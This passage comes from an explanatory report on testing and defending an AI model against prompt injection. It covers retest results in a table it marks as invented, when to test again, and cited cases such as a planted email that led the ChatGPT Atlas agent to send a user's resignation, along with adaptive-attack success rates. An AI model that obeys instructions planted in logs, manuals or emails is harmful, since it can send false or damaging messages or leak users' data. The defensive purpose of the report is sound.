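Finally, the team gives the assistant ordinary work and compares the results with those from before the repair. Some test logs should contain legitimate instructions, such as a technician's request to ignore readings from a disconnected sensor. Li and colleagues included helpful instructions like this in all their tasks. Some filters failed to distinguish them from attacks, which reduced the share of completed tasks to nearly zero.

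The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original log leads to a false note | 30 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| New variants in logs lead to a false note | 34 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction in a manual page leads to a false note | 22 of 200 | 21 of 200 |
| Assistant writes a correct and complete note on an ordinary log | 184 of 200 | 162 of 200 |

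The repair worked for logs but had no effect on the manual, so the finding should stay open until the company has dealt with that route too. The repair also spoiled 22 notes. If most of those notes lacked a remark about a disconnected sensor, the developers could add a field for the times when a sensor was off, and test again.

Small losses of usefulness are hard to measure. In *Authority Is Not a String*, a coding agent with narrow permissions completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 for an unrestricted one. Chance could easily produce a difference of four. But the researchers also examined the failures and found two in which the system had withheld a permission the agent needed. The pump manufacturer's team should check its own failed cases for missing permissions, which are usually easy to fix.

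### When to test again

A successful retest applies to the system as it was that day. Five kinds of change call for a new one.

- A new model, including a vendor's update to the old one. CAISI reports that resistance to hijacking did not consistently rise with a model's capability, so a better model may be easier to mislead.
- New documents. The company can't run a full test after every edit to the manual, but it should run one when it adds a new kind of source or lets a new group of people write to an old one. A monthly test with harmless markers could cover ordinary edits.
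- New fine-tuning data. Besides the risks of the new tickets themselves, a repair made through training can disappear if the next version starts from the original weights and the developers leave out the security examples.
- A new tool. Even a harmless-looking one may give an attacker another action or another way to send data out.
- A wider permission. The attack success rate may stay exactly the same while the damage from each success grows, so the team has to check what the assistant can now reach.

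The company should also schedule tests even when the system hasn't changed, because attackers keep improving. CAISI argues that security evaluations have to evolve constantly for this reason.

### Whether prompt injection can become a manageable risk

Microsoft's red team has compared prompt injection with buffer overflows, flaws in which input overruns the memory set aside for it and can let an attacker take control of the program. Engineers never eliminated buffer overflows, but they made them much harder to exploit. The comparison suggests that companies could likewise reduce injection to a manageable risk through layers of defence and continual repair. The last of the lessons from Bullwinkel and colleagues is still that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

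OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses an automated attacker to find weaknesses in Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, before outsiders do. In one test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against this kind of attack. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but that repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses quickly can keep reducing the risk.

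*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* lists the measures that fixed buffer overflows, including checking the length of inputs and marking memory as data that the computer must not run. A language model has no equivalent mark, which weakens the comparison with prompt injection. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises designers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an injection. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The Decoder finds it hard to justify agents for banking or confidential documents until somebody solves the problem.

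Measurements support both optimists and pessimists about whether defenses can withstand attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reproduces figures from Anthropic in which an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so an attacker who can keep trying would usually get through. Kurakin and colleagues also broke models that had seemed robust. The more recent test of Claude Code, in which all 720 attacks failed, supports the optimists.

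Since both sides expect some attacks to succeed, a company has to consider how many attempts an attacker will get and how much harm one success would do. If all 400 of the pump manufacturer's yearly uploads contained the false-note attack and it worked on 0.5% of them, the company would get about two false notes a year. It might reasonably accept that, because an engineer could correct them from earlier versions. It can't undo the leak of a customer log or advice that has already led someone to disable a safety device, so for those harms it should design the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow instructions in planted text.
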